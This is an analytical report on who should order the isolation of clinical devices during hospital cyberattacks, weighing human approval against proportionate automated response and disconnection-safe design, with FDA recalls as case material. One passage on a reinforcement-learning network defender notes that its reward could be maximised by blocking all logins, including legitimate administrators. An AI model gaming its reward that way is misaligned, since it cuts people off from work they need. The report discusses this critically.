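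The need for the manufacturer's support is a weaker argument for human approval than it first appears, because an analyst who isolates a device by hand alters it just as much as software does and is unlikely to reach the manufacturer at 3 a.m. The advice mainly supports asking manufacturers in advance which connections a device can safely lose, and a hospital could build the answers into an automatic rule as easily as into instructions for staff. HICP does not settle who should give the order either. The chapter that Compliancy Group reproduces lists three kinds of suspicious event on a device network: a scanning sweep, an unknown computer trying to reach remote-access ports, and contact with a decoy machine. It names the logs to watch for each event but not the person who may order a disconnection.

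### A certain interruption and a suspected attack

When software isolates a device, the device loses its networked functions whether or not the alert was true, while waiting does harm only if there is an attack. The decision therefore depends on how likely the alert is to be true and how much harm disconnection would do while staff check it. If one alert in ten is true, an attack would have to do more than ten times that harm in the same period to justify isolating at once, even if isolation stopped it completely.

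A check is most useful when early information is poor, which is common. The *Medical Device Cybersecurity Playbook*, written by the non-profit MITRE under contract with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes cyber incidents as "no notice" events with insufficient or inaccurate information in the early stages. A few minutes of investigation might show that the workstation's new internet address belongs to the manufacturer and that an engineer is installing an update. But MITRE also warns that confusion and delay during an incident may harm care, so the playbook supports a short check more than an open-ended one. The playbook is not FDA policy, and hospitals do not have to follow it.

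The claim that interruption is certain should be qualified, because losing a connection does not always harm a patient. The argument is much stronger for the central workstation than for an infusion pump that keeps working offline, and even a blank central screen may do no harm if a nurse is at the bedside.

Asking first also warns the ward, a benefit that does not depend on anyone's judgement of the alert. A nurse who knows that the screen is about to go dark can move to the fallback before it does, which reduces *D*. Software could provide much of this benefit by sending a warning and waiting a minute or two before it acts. Supporters of human approval would answer that a warning helps only if somebody has read it, and only a reply shows that somebody has.

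### What CISA and its partners advise

The most direct official statement about AI and safety decisions comes from outside health care. It appears in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published in December 2025 with eight partner agencies in the United States and six other countries. Operational technology is programmable equipment that monitors or controls something physical. The agencies' examples include dams and traffic systems, but an infusion pump would fit the definition.

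The agencies write that AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, referring to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They explain that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. In their view, humans are ultimately responsible for physical safety.

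It is less clear how much of the guidance applies to automatic isolation. Its strongest sentence names language models, while many security products use other kinds of machine learning or fixed rules. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that Marcus Fowler, who heads Darktrace's US government business, read the guidance as urging caution about "LLM-first" approaches to safety decisions. That reading suits Darktrace, which sells autonomous response and is among the contributors the agencies thank. However, the agencies doubt the reliability of AI in general, and they say operators can also apply the guidance to simpler automation.

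The agencies mostly discuss AI that helps to run equipment, such as a model that predicts when a generator will fail. They do not discuss whether security software may disconnect a device from a network. They list autonomous defence among the systems on business networks and do not object to it there. They use "safety" to mean physical safety, so disconnecting an office computer would rarely be a safety decision, though disconnecting the screen that a nurse relies on for alarms probably would be. Their advice therefore supports human approval before disconnecting clinical devices in use, but only by inference, and it is voluntary.

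CISA and its partners recommend that operators compare a system's false positives with the base rate, or how often the real event occurs. If attacks on infusion pumps are very rare, even a good detector could raise more false alarms about pumps than true ones. A hospital that has not made this comparison does not know *p* and has little basis for letting software skip the check.

### A model hospital with a learning defender

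Researchers have begun to build testbeds where such decisions could be tested without risk to patients. *An Emulation-Anchored Digital Twin Testbed for Cyberattack and Defense Analysis* (Rawat, Bairagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated hospital that runs as separate programs on one ordinary computer. It has a patient-record system, an archive for scans and a controller for heating and ventilation, with firewalls dividing the network into zones. Small programs imitate insulin pumps and pacemakers by generating streams of data. An operator can use a dashboard to watch each machine and block traffic between any two.

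In the test attack, an intruder guesses passwords until one works on an internet-facing server. The intruder then tunnels from that server to an administrator's machine and sends random values to the ventilation controller. The researchers trained a software agent to stop the password guessing. The agent receives traffic counts grouped by source address, destination port and protocol. It can block or allow an address or a port, or do nothing.

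The agent learns by reinforcement, trying actions and gradually favouring those it predicts will earn the most reward over time. It receives +1 if neither the server nor the administrator's machine has recorded a failed login in the past five seconds, and −1 if both are under attack. Rawat and colleagues report that over repeated attacks it learned firewall settings that countered the login guessing.

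The reward includes no penalty for blocking legitimate traffic, so an agent could in principle earn a perfect score by closing the login port to everyone, including administrators who need it to repair the hospital's systems. An agent trained on the same reward for a medical network could cut off a monitor's feed without penalty. Designers could add a penalty for lost clinical connections, but they would have to put a number on the harm, which depends on the patient.

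Rawat and colleagues want operators to stay in charge because blocking traffic or isolating a service may contain an attack but also disrupt essential hospital work. In their plan, the agent analyses the situation at machine speed, and operators can approve, change or override its high-impact actions. Their experiment did not test this principle. The agent acted on its own in the model hospital, and they leave operator approval to future work. These operators would also be security staff, who would know little more about the patient than the software does.

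The way the dashboard scores machines is another reason for someone to check. Once the system flags a machine as compromised, it raises the suspicion score of every machine that the first one is allowed to contact, and raises it more for those with more severe known flaws. A machine can therefore become suspect without doing anything unusual. In a real hospital, this would be likely to happen to old medical devices that nobody can patch. Treating them as exposed is reasonable, but a high score of this kind is weak evidence that an attacker has reached them.

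The testbed leaves out much of what would matter on a ward, including patients, nurses, physical medical devices and the manufacturers' built-in software. The agent trained against only one kind of attack. The researchers ran the system for five minutes of normal operation, and no machine reached the threshold for suspicion. However, they had set the threshold so that normal traffic would stay below it, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms in a hospital. They also did not compare an agent acting alone with one that waits for approval, which is the comparison a hospital would need.

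### When nobody qualified is available

The main objection to human approval is that the right person may not answer in time. Criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes to reach a second machine in CrowdStrike's 2025 cases, and much of that time may pass before the first alert. If the analyst calls the unit and nobody answers for an hour, the hospital has in effect decided to leave the workstation connected. Large attacks can make the delay longer. *Prepare Now for Critical Device Security Incidents* gives a figure of about 12 medical devices per hospital bed, which would mean 3,600 in a 300-bed hospital. If 40 of them raise alerts together, one analyst cannot talk to staff about all of them at once.

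Supporters reply that the hospital can make most of the decision beforehand. Philip Bezanson, a lawyer quoted in *Prepare Now for Critical Device Security Incidents*, says staff will not have time to consult a binder and need a team that already knows what to do. MITRE suggests agreements with neighbouring hospitals to lend devices or take patients, which would make it easier to give up a compromised machine. It also concedes that many hospitals will be unable to follow all its recommendations. Participants in the London workshop agreed that hospitals should treat cyberattacks as major incidents and reuse their existing crisis plans. Those plans could save time if they already name someone to take charge at night.

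Preparation also makes it easier to find a qualified person. The hospital can agree in advance that the analyst judges whether the threat is real, and that the nurse in charge only has to say whether anyone is relying on the device and whether staff can manage without it for now. Most experienced nurses could answer both questions in a minute. The hospital cannot answer them in a written plan, because nobody can know months ahead which patients will be relying on the device.

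The hospital still has to decide what happens if nobody replies. It could let the software isolate the workstation after, say, five minutes without a reply, but that would be an automated response, close to Kott's proposal. Or it could keep the workstation connected until someone answers, which protects the patients who depend on it but gives an attacker more time. A strict supporter of human approval has to choose the second option for any device that may be in use, and accept that an attack will sometimes spread from it.

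## The case for proportionate response

People who favour proportionate response would let software act on clinical devices without approval, but would match the strength of the action to the threat, the device and the patient. If an alert came from a workstation in an intensive care unit, the software might stop the workstation from opening shared folders, leave the patient monitors' signals alone, and ask an analyst whether to go further. If the same alert came from a printer in the billing office, the software would disconnect the printer from the network.

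Supporters accept that attackers can move faster than staff and that software cannot tell how much a patient depends on a machine. But they point out that there are usually options between full isolation and doing nothing until staff respond. They would require human approval for actions that would be dangerous if the alert were wrong, and automate the rest.

### The proposed principles

Different authors have proposed different parts of this view, and their proposals come to seven principles.

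An automatic action should be necessary, meaning that existing defences do not already stop the threat. *Applying "Low-Regret" Methodology for Response to Indicators* (Frick, 2021) includes this test in a procedure for blocking internet addresses, websites and files that threat reports link to attackers. Before blocking an item, the software discards likely false alarms and checks whether the organisation's tools already block it. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, applies a similar test to devices. If a device has a known flaw but nobody is exploiting it, Censinet would keep it in service with extra safeguards.

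Censinet also tells hospitals to choose the least disruptive control that still contains the threat, which is the core of this view. *Survivor* (2019) describes an intrusion-response system with the same aim for ordinary computers running common operating systems. The system selects responses that reduce availability the least and keep a service's core functions running. The US health department similarly advises against limiting a medical device's essential functions, although its advice concerns permanent segmentation.

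Device tiers sort equipment in advance by how its loss would affect patients. The Cloud Security Alliance's playbook (2021) has seven classes, each with its own handling instructions. Brian Russell, who wrote it with Christopher Frenz, said that some devices must stay available for treatment even after an attacker has compromised them. Frenz told Healthcare IT News that staff can usually take a wireless blood-pressure cuff off the network and swap it for another, but that taking a telemetry system's central station offline may require changes to nurses' work and to staffing. The intensive care workstation is much the same kind of machine as the central station.

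Censinet sorts devices into three tiers and bases the response on both the tier and the strength of the evidence. If an attacker has definitely compromised a lower-tier device, staff disconnect it immediately. If the device is keeping a patient alive, they add safeguards and watch it closely, and isolate it only after moving the patient to a backup. The middle tier includes scanners, drug cabinets and monitors with backup coverage. But Censinet's *How to Build Endpoint Threat Containment Protocols* defines the middle tier as machines that expose many patient records. The same device could therefore rank differently in Censinet's two sets of tiers, because one is based on harm to health and the other partly on loss of data.

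A device's tier also cannot show what the device is doing right now, so Censinet wants the responsible clinician to confirm the patient's condition before anyone disconnects a device in use.

Frenz's reason for confirming a fallback first was that nobody can unplug a patient's respirator, infected or not, without a plan for the patient. In *SEAL-DT*, Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues (2026) turn this into a rule that software can enforce. They built a digital twin, a software model that tracks a physical system, for a simulated patient monitor. The software may isolate the monitor only if it has the authority and the technical means, and only if the monitor is non-essential or an approved backup is running. In the main test, the monitor began sending unusually heavy traffic to a new destination, and the software raised an alert and requested isolation. The safety rule blocked the request because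 there was no backup, but it allowed isolation in a second test with a backup running.

Both results follow from how the researchers wrote the rule. The tests therefore show that software can apply the rule consistently, but Varlamis and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not establish clinical safety. The reported outcomes also omit any spread of the attack from the monitor, so they do not show how much a refusal would harm the rest of the hospital.

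Automatic actions should also be temporary and easy to reverse. Frick recommends designing each block so that staff can undo it if they need the address or file, and keeping a record for review. Censinet sets time limits on the safeguards that a hospital uses when it cannot isolate a critical device. Microsoft's product, by contrast, includes isolation that ends automatically.

The last principle is to notify the ward. According to TechTarget's *Best Practices for Responding to Medical Device Security Incidents*, the Alliance's playbook has the response team notify clinical leaders and coordinate the device's disconnection with changes to the patient's care. Censinet suggests telling a clinical liaison within five minutes of the start of containment, so the central screen could be dark for several minutes before the nurses learn why.

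| Principle | Official, scholarly or professional source | Vendor source |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Frick | Censinet |
| Least disruptive sufficient action | *Survivor*, for ordinary computers; US health department, in part | Censinet |
| Device tiers | Cloud Security Alliance | Censinet, ReliaQuest |
| Regard for current use | Varlamis and colleagues, who check only whether a device is essential | Censinet, which adds a bedside check |
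| Fallback confirmed first | Varlamis and colleagues | Censinet |
| Time limit and reversibility | Frick, on reversibility only | Microsoft, Censinet |
| Notice to the ward | TechTarget, on the Alliance's playbook | Censinet, which adds a deadline |

Automatic expiry, the bedside check and the five-minute deadline come only from vendors. The other principles have broader support, but none of it is binding. CISA funded and published *Applying Low Regret Methodology for Response to Indicators White Paper*, by Frick of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The paper carries a disclaimer that the views are Frick's own and an archive notice that the content may not reflect current policy. MITRE's *Medical Device Cybersecurity Regional Preparedness Response Companion Guide* (2022) aims to limit both interruptions to care and direct harm to patients, which implies some weighing of one against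 the other.

### When acting at once is worth it

A simple calculation can determine how sure the software should be before it acts, a threshold the principles do not set. Suppose staff need 20 minutes to review an alert and learn whether it is true. The software can isolate the device now and release it if the review finds nothing, or leave it connected and isolate it only if the review confirms an attack.

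Let *p* be the probability that the alert is true. Let *L* be the harm that the hospital averts, if the attack is real, by isolating now instead of after the review. Let *C* be the harm of having the device disconnected during the review. Isolating now costs *C* in any case and averts *p* times *L* on average, so the software should act at once only if:

*pL* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*L*

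If *C* is as large as *L*, no alert can justify immediate isolation, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

*L* covers only harm that isolation would prevent during those 20 minutes. It includes damage to other machines the attacker would have reached, but not records the attacker has already copied. If the attacker would have encrypted the workstation in that time, the loss of the screen also counts towards *L*. *C* has to include any time the device takes to reconnect after its release.

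In this invented example, isolating any of three devices would prevent 100 arbitrary units of harm if the attack were real. Disconnecting an office printer for 20 minutes causes 1 unit of harm. Disconnecting an idle scanner causes 10, because an emergency patient might need it. Disconnecting a bedside monitor in a closed side room causes 80, because nurses rely on the central screen to see the patient's readings. Isolation is therefore justified above a 1% chance that the alert is true for the printer, 10% for the scanner and 80% for the monitor. An alert with a 50% chance of being true would justify isolating the printer and the scanner but not the monitor.

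Now suppose the software can block file sharing alone. The attacker could still use other routes, so the block averts 60 units instead of 100. But it interferes much less with the device's work, so *C* falls to 0.2 for the printer, 1 for the scanner and 4 for the monitor.

| Device (invented numbers) | Isolate rather than wait if *p* exceeds | Block file sharing rather than wait if *p* exceeds | Isolate rather than block if *p* exceeds |
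|---|---|---|---|
| Office printer | 1% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Idle scanner | 10% | 1.7% | 22.5% |
| Monitor in use | 80% | 6.7% | Never |

For the monitor, the software could block file sharing on an alert far too weak to justify isolation. The last column compares the two actions. Isolating the scanner averts 40 more units than blocking file sharing but causes 9 more, so it is better only if *p* exceeds 9/40, or 22.5%. If *p* is 15%, isolating the scanner is better than waiting, but blocking file sharing is better than either. A hospital that considered only isolation would therefore isolate too readily.

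Isolating the monitor causes 76 more units of harm than the block and averts only 40 more, so the block is better at any level of confidence in the alert, including the 99% that Microsoft claims for its containment actions. Isolation could be better with different numbers, for example if the block did little to stop the attack.

Most of the principles affect *C*. Tiers and checks on current use help estimate it, a time limit caps it, and notifying the ward and confirming a fallback reduce it. If a nurse were already standing beside the monitor, *C* might be 5 instead of 80, and a 5% chance of an attack would be enough to make isolation better than waiting. *p* has to be estimated separately, and the estimate depends on how often the software is wrong about clinical devices.

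The rule in *SEAL-DT* instead forbids isolating an essential monitor that has no backup, whatever the values of *p* and *L*. A hospital might want an absolute limit like this for devices whose loss could kill someone within minutes. However, it then could not isolate such a device even if an attack were certain and spreading, although it could still use a milder action.

### Research on cost-sensitive response

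Computer scientists call this kind of weighing cost-sensitive intrusion response. Most of their work concerns networks that don't support patient care. The 2025 thesis *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* sets out the operator's basic problem, which is to balance stopping the attack against the risk of disrupting services.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *High-Benefit/Low-Regret Automated Actions as Common Practice* (2018) gives a practical version, sorting actions by benefit and regret. Benefit depends largely on whether the threat is confirmed, and regret on how likely the action is to disrupt operations, so they correspond roughly to *pL* and *C*. Automation is already routine where benefit is high and regret is low, as when antivirus software removes known malware. The paper recommends that organisations add automation first where both are low,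 such as blocking a suspicious address that nobody there has ever tried to contact. Where both are high, it calls for human oversight of the response and favours preventing the attack over reacting to it. Where benefit is low and regret is high, it advises against automation and recommends more investigation instead. Isolating a monitor in use because of an unconfirmed alert would fall into this last category.

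A general matrix can still be unsuitable for a hospital. The laboratory rates locking an account after repeated failed logins as low regret, but that rating would be wrong for an account that a whole ward shares.

Frick defines low regret more strictly, as an action that is extremely unlikely to disrupt operations whether or not the warning is correct. The software can then act without knowing *p* precisely, because *C* is close to zero. Frick's main test is whether anyone in the organisation has ever used the suspicious address, website or file. If nobody is known to have used it, the software blocks it, and otherwise it goes to an analyst. In earlier pilot work, Frick's laboratory found that up to 99% of correct warnings concerned items nobody in the organisation had used. These results support automatically blocking unfamiliar outside addresses in a hospital, but show little about isolating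 a device that staff use every day, because the pilot work dealt with addresses and files.

*Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) gives mathematical support for using a threshold. It models a defender who watches alerts and login attempts and updates the probability that an attack has begun. At each step the defender can act or keep watching. The paper proves that no strategy does better than acting as soon as the probability passes a certain threshold. Unlike the *C*/*L* rule, which compares acting now with waiting for a single review, this model lets evidence build up. The software could therefore wait after one weak alert and act after a second, even if nobody had reviewed either.

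*Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) extends the result to a defender who can take several actions in turn. Each action requires at least as much evidence as the one before it. This resembles a graduated response that begins with a narrow block and ends with isolation. But the theorem concerns the order in which a defender uses a limited number of actions, and a hospital would still have to work out how each action would affect a patient.

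Other researchers have tried to quantify the disruption that responses cause. *REACT* (2024), which covers attacks on intelligent vehicles, scores a response's effect on availability and on performance as 0, 1, 10 or 100, then combines the two with adjustable weights. It also distinguishes methods that give each response a fixed score from methods that recalculate the score from real-time data. A hospital's device tiers are a kind of fixed score, while a check on whether a patient is using the device would update the score as conditions change.

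*Joint Security-vs-QoS Game Theoretical Optimization for Intrusion Response Mechanisms* (2023) discusses deprivation cost, the economic value of people's suffering when they lose access to a good or service after a disaster. The paper adapts the idea to the losses of companies under attack, but a patient who loses monitoring is closer to the original meaning.

Industry has adopted little of the decision-theoretic research. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the heavy computation it requires and to a lack of trust.

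### A simulation with clinical priorities

*Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues, 2026) factors clinical importance into a simulated attack. Five of the six authors work for MediTechSafe, a security company, and the sixth works for TeamLogic IT, so they may have a commercial interest in the approach.

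Their network has 100 synthetic nodes, each standing for a device or service, in five groups that represent clinical functions. An attack compromises some nodes at random, then has three rounds to spread along the links between nodes. Each compromised node also has a 5% to 55% chance of losing its clinical function, with higher chances for nodes that are more important to care. The researchers average the results over 100 runs.

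When the simulated defenders respond, they rank the compromised nodes by a clinical-priority score and isolate as many as their capacity allows, starting with the highest. The score is:

*Q* = *r* × *d* × *f* × *k*

Here *r* is the node's clinical relevance, *d* is how much a clinical protocol depends on it, *f* is its potential to affect patients directly, and *k* is its general criticality. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The score is the product of all four, so a low value on one factor lowers the whole score. In a hypothetical example, a monitor with 0.9 on every factor would score 0.66. A laboratory server with the same values except 0.1 for direct effect on patients would score only 0.07, although an emergency physician might be waiting for its results.

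Delaying isolation increased both cyber exposure and clinical impact. With capacity to isolate ten nodes before the attack's first round of spread, mean cyber exposure was 19.699 and the clinical-impact index was 3.412. With a delay of two rounds, they rose to 24.868 (up 26%) and 4.231 (up 24%). Cyber exposure adds up the compromised nodes, weighted by their criticality and access privileges. The clinical index adds up the priority scores of the nodes that lost their function. A round does not correspond to any number of minutes, so the result supports acting sooner but does not show how much harm a 20-minute review would add.

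Patel and colleagues also describe a generic response, which isolates compromised nodes in order of their identification numbers. However, their response results include no figures comparing it with the priority-based response, so it is unclear whether the clinical ranking helps. There is some reason to doubt that it does, because in the model as described, isolating a compromised node stops it from infecting others but does not restore its function, and none of the four factors in the score directly affects how far an attack spreads from that node.

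The ranking could also conflict with proportionate response. It prioritizes isolating the compromised devices that matter most to care, which are often the ones patients can least do without. This causes no harm in the simulation because the model omits the clinical hazards of disconnection, in effect setting *C* to zero. Patel and colleagues warn that a device ranked first for isolation may not be safe to disconnect at once, particularly during a procedure, and that their model is not a rule for clinical use. They advise hospitals to decide beforehand which connections staff can block immediately and which require coordination with clinicians.

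Other experiments in the paper compare technical and clinical harm. When the researchers raised protocol dependency from 0.2 to 1.0, the clinical index rose from 1.021 to 7.567 while cyber exposure stayed the same. They conclude that technical exposure alone can be a poor guide to clinical consequences. The conclusion is reasonable, but the result follows largely from how the index is defined. Dependency is one of its factors, so raising it fivefold would multiply the index by five even if no more nodes failed.

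The model also gives some support to measures other than isolation. Prevention alone cut cyber exposure by 32.7%, containment that slowed the attack's spread cut it by 25.2%, and the two together cut it by 60.1%. Exposure was 56.3% higher in a well-connected network than in a segmented one. Patel and colleagues chose all the probabilities without calibrating them against real hospitals, so these percentages describe only the model.

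### Difficulties in applying the rule

Critics can object that the rule requires numbers hospitals do not have. A hospital would struggle to estimate how much harm 20 minutes without a central screen would cause, or how much damage an attacker would do in that time. Any figures it entered would be guesses, but they would look like calculated values.

One reply is that rough ratings are enough. *Survivor* uses ratings such as "low" and "high" because it assumes that organisations lack records of past intrusions and accurate values for their assets. It accepts that such ratings are prone to bias and inaccuracy, but they need less data and are easier to understand. A nurse and an analyst could probably agree that disconnecting a printer does little harm and disconnecting a ventilator could do a great deal.

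Rough ratings work better for some devices than for others. In the invented example, doubling the printer's *C* raises its isolation threshold from 1% to 2%, which would hardly change any decision. Doubling the monitor's *C* raises its threshold from 80% to 160%, so isolation is never justified. Rough ratings are good enough for the printer but too imprecise to decide whether to isolate the monitor, which is the harder decision. They can still support the narrow block on the monitor, because the threshold for that block would rise only from 6.7% to 13.3%.

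The harm of a mild action can also be hard to see. Censinet warns that changing a device's connections may silently break dependencies that staff do not know about, such as the time signal for its alarms or the drug library an infusion pump uses to catch dosing errors. A hospital could therefore underestimate *C* for a block that leaves the readings on the screen untouched. Censinet recommends involving biomedical engineers, who could check these dependencies before an attack.

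Tiers also require a reliable list of devices, and TechTarget reports that hospitals often struggle to keep one. An error in the list can put a device in the wrong tier, and a gap can distort *L*. Frenz told Healthcare IT News that if a hospital finds a vulnerable infusion pump and checks only pumps of the same model, it could miss a CT machine and several respirators that contain the same software component.

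*Enabling Automation in Security Operations* (Watson, 2021) distinguishes authoritative sources, which are accurate but often incomplete or out of date, from primary sources, which have some information about everything. Waiting for an authoritative source can delay the response, so Watson suggests deciding in advance when a primary source, backed by other evidence, is good enough. A hospital could use its device list as the primary source and check it against network traffic. If a machine listed as an office computer receives signals from a dozen bedside monitors, the list is probably wrong.

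Some devices will remain unidentified. Treating them all as life-critical protects patients but gives attackers machines that the software will not isolate, while treating them all as office equipment lets the software isolate them but puts patients at risk. A narrow automatic block is a reasonable default because it usually does less harm than full isolation if the device turns out to be in use.

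A ladder of actions may also cause delay. If the software tries a narrow block and waits to see whether it works before considering isolation, an attacker may already have moved to another machine. In the fastest case CrowdStrike recorded in 2025, that move took 27 seconds. Softer containment can also be slower to carry out, taking minutes to hours by Censinet's estimate, compared with minutes for hard isolation. Drastic action is sometimes necessary. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* describes shutting down compromised systems as key to limiting WannaCry in 2017.

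Supporters can answer that the software need not start with the mildest action. It can go straight to isolation if the evidence is strong and the device is not in use. The hospital can also prepare the milder actions in advance so that none takes hours. But nobody can be sure during an attack which action will be enough. If file sharing is blocked, an attacker may switch to remote-access tools, and the block would then prevent much less than the hospital expected.

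The rule also considers one device at a time, so software that applies it separately to each alert can underestimate the combined harm. A nurse may be able to watch one disconnected monitor but not ten, so isolating ten can do far more than ten times the harm of isolating one. The hospital could limit how many devices in a unit the software may disconnect without approval, although a fast attack on that unit might then spread before anyone approves more disconnections.

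For devices in use, even the vendors' versions of the ladder usually leave the last step to a person. ReliaQuest refers containment of clinically critical systems to a human, and Censinet gives clinical leaders a veto over high-risk actions. Watson suggests that software could shorten the wait by preparing a quarantine, attaching the evidence and even the code that would carry it out, and leaving an analyst to approve it. If the nurse in charge does not answer the phone at 3 a.m., the workstation stays connected, as it would under strict human approval. But the software has already blocked its file sharing, so the attacker has fewer ways to reach other machines while the analyst keeps calling the ward.

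## The case for making disconnection safe in advance

Deciding who may disconnect a clinical device is hard only because disconnecting it can harm a patient. On the fourth view, that harm is a design fault that hospitals and manufacturers should fix before an attack. Devices would keep treating and monitoring patients without a network, and hospitals would divide their networks so that an intruder on one machine could reach few others. A mistaken or slow isolation would then do little damage, and it would matter much less whether software or an analyst ordered it.

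The rule for proportionate response shows why hospitals need both measures. In the invented example of the monitor in a closed side room, isolating at once required an 80% chance of an attack, because disconnection would do 80 units of harm (*C*) and immediate isolation would prevent 100 if the attack was real (*L*). If the hospital adds an alarm that staff can hear from the corridor, and *C* falls to 8, isolation is worthwhile above 8%. If it also divides its network, and *L* falls to 20, the threshold rises to 40% because acting quickly prevents less harm. But both possible mistakes now do less harm. Isolating when there is no attack does 8 units of harm instead of 80, and waiting during a real attack allows 20 instead of 100.

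### Dividing the network by clinical function

Segmentation protects patients best when devices that a ward uses together share a network zone. If a hospital puts all its bedside monitors in one zone and all its central workstations in another, cutting off either zone blanks every central screen in the building. Staff can close the boundary around a unit without interrupting its central display if the unit's monitors share a zone with the workstation that displays them. In the 3 a.m. example, a boundary that never allowed file sharing would also have stopped the workstation from opening folders elsewhere in the hospital, without anyone having to make a decision.

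*Information Technology and Medical Technology Personnel´s Perception Regarding Segmentation of Medical Devices* (Johansson, Jönsson and colleagues, 2020) compares segmentation to the fire zones of a building, which slow a fire and let firefighters tackle it section by section. The comparison also suggests a limit, because a fire zone does not save the room where the fire starts. An infected workstation could still attack the monitors in its own zone, and ransomware could still encrypt the workstation.

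To set a boundary, a hospital needs a list of the traffic each device requires, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to write it. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance for companies preparing to market a device, suggests that labelling list the network ports a device uses, the direction of traffic through each and the approved destinations. A manufacturer's list could also include rare but legitimate connections that a list built from past traffic can miss.

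A hospital can also protect a device that nobody can patch with an intrusion prevention system, which examines network traffic and blocks messages that match a known attack before they reach the device. Johansson and colleagues speculate that WannaCry would have done less damage if all of England's hospitals had segmented their medical equipment beforehand, especially with such systems in place. They did not test this, but segmentation did slow the attack in Patel and colleagues' simulation. Johansson and colleagues also warn that a simple application-layer firewall, which filters messages by their content, cannot stop camouflaged malware.

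### Devices that keep working alone

Manufacturers can separate the part of a device that communicates from the part that treats the patient. *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* (Woods, Coravos and Corman, 2019) describes a demonstration at a 2017 press event held by the ventilator maker Dräger. German journalists learned to break into a basic installation of Windows XP, which had been unsupported for three years, and gained complete control of the ventilators. They then tried similar techniques on the version of Windows XP that Dräger used in some of its current products and failed. Professional testers who tried later could not break in over the network either.

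Dräger had disabled functions the device did not need, encrypted data in transit and isolated the networked parts from those that deliver care. The demonstration, held at the company's own event, cannot show how much each measure contributed. It tested whether an intruder could get in, but not whether the ventilator would keep working after a sudden disconnection. Separation should help with both, since a therapy module that does not rely on the network module can keep working without it. However, Woods and colleagues cite two FDA safety notices about Hospira infusion pumps that failed to separate safety-critical components from the others.

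Woods and colleagues also want devices to make failures evident and to default to a safe mode when they must fail. For example, a bedside monitor could keep measuring, sound its alarms more loudly and show a message that it has lost contact with the central station. Without the message, a nurse might assume that a colleague at the central screen was still watching.

A device that can work locally may still react badly to network problems. *GE Healthcare, LLC recalls Solar 8000i Patient Monitoring System*, Consumer Recalls USA's summary of an FDA recall, reports that Solar 8000i bedside monitors on the same network may all restart at once if the network stays overloaded for a long time. The restart is part of their design. A hospital therefore has to find out what each model does when its network fails, preferably by testing it with no patient attached.

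### Contec, Impella and Portrait Core

Three recent cases show how much the harm from disconnection varies between devices. All three concerned vulnerabilities and allowed time to plan, so they are only indirect evidence about sudden isolation during an attack.

The first involves the Contec CMS8000, a patient monitor in which US authorities found a backdoor. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) based its advice on how each hospital used the monitor. Staff who relied on it to follow a patient from another location should unplug it and stop using it, while others could keep using it at the bedside after unplugging the network cable and disabling any wireless connection. The FDA warned that an attacker might exploit all the vulnerable monitors on a network at once, but knew of no incidents, injuries or deaths linked to the flaws.

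In July 2025, Contec released a patch that removed the monitor's networking entirely. With the patch installed, staff had to be with a patient to read their vital signs. This made the monitor safe for some wards but useless for others. A hospital whose device list recorded only models could not use it to identify which Contec monitors it could safely disconnect.

The Impella controller runs a small pump that supports a patient's heart. In October 2025, its maker, Abiomed, told hospitals about security flaws that could let an attacker take control of the device or stop the pump, which could kill the patient. According to the FDA's *Alert* on the controller, Abiomed arranged to take the controllers off the network, and hospitals could then keep using them as intended. The FDA classed the correction as the most serious type of recall, although nobody had reported an attack or any harm to patients.

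The controller for an Impella heart pump would be in the top tier of almost any ranking of equipment by patient dependence, yet it can do its main job without a network. Hospitals that use device tiers therefore need to rate losing the connection separately from losing the device. Otherwise the security software might keep the controller connected, which the patient does not need, and leave the pump exposed to an attacker.

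However, Abiomed's instructions do not authorize security software to cut the connection. A company representative arranges the change, and a hospital that wants to act sooner has to contact the company for instructions. Restarting the controller is also far more dangerous than taking it off the network. A separate software fault can make the controller restart by itself, and the FDA says the pump may then take up to 75 seconds to return to its previous level of support. By April 27, 2026, Abiomed had linked two serious injuries and one death to that fault. A response tool that rebooted a suspicious controller could create the same danger.

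GE HealthCare's Portrait Mobile depends much more on its connection. Wearable sensors measure a patient's oxygen level, pulse and breathing rate and send the readings to a smartphone-sized monitor. GE HealthCare (2023) says the system lets patients leave their beds and helps staff catch deterioration early. According to Innolitics, which publishes information about cleared devices, the readings then go to Portrait Core Services, the software that lets the system's components communicate. Staff can follow the patient on a central viewer.

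On July 10, 2026, GE notified hospitals of a security vulnerability in one version of this software. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare Portrait Core* (2026) covers 11 units worldwide. GE told customers that they could keep using the system until it corrected the flaw, and asked them to follow their hospital's network and security policies. GE may not have told them to disconnect because the system needs a connection, but it gave no reason. The vulnerability may also have been less serious than the Impella flaws, since the FDA put it in a lower recall class.

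A correction that GE issued ten days later is better evidence of the dependence, though it was unrelated to any attack. A software update could stop monitoring at the hub and the central viewer and reset all alarm settings to factory defaults, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall GE Healthcare Portrait* (2026). GE told hospitals to set up alternative monitoring for patients before updating. RT Magazine reports that GE knew of no serious injuries or deaths from the fault as of July 29. The portable monitor can also sound its own alarms if a hospital configures it to, as Innolitics notes, so losing the central viewer doesn't necessarily silence every alarm.

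The reset alarms also show that restoring a system can be dangerous. A monitor might return to the central screen after an interruption with alarm limits that do not suit the patient, so staff who release a device from isolation should check its settings as well as its connection.

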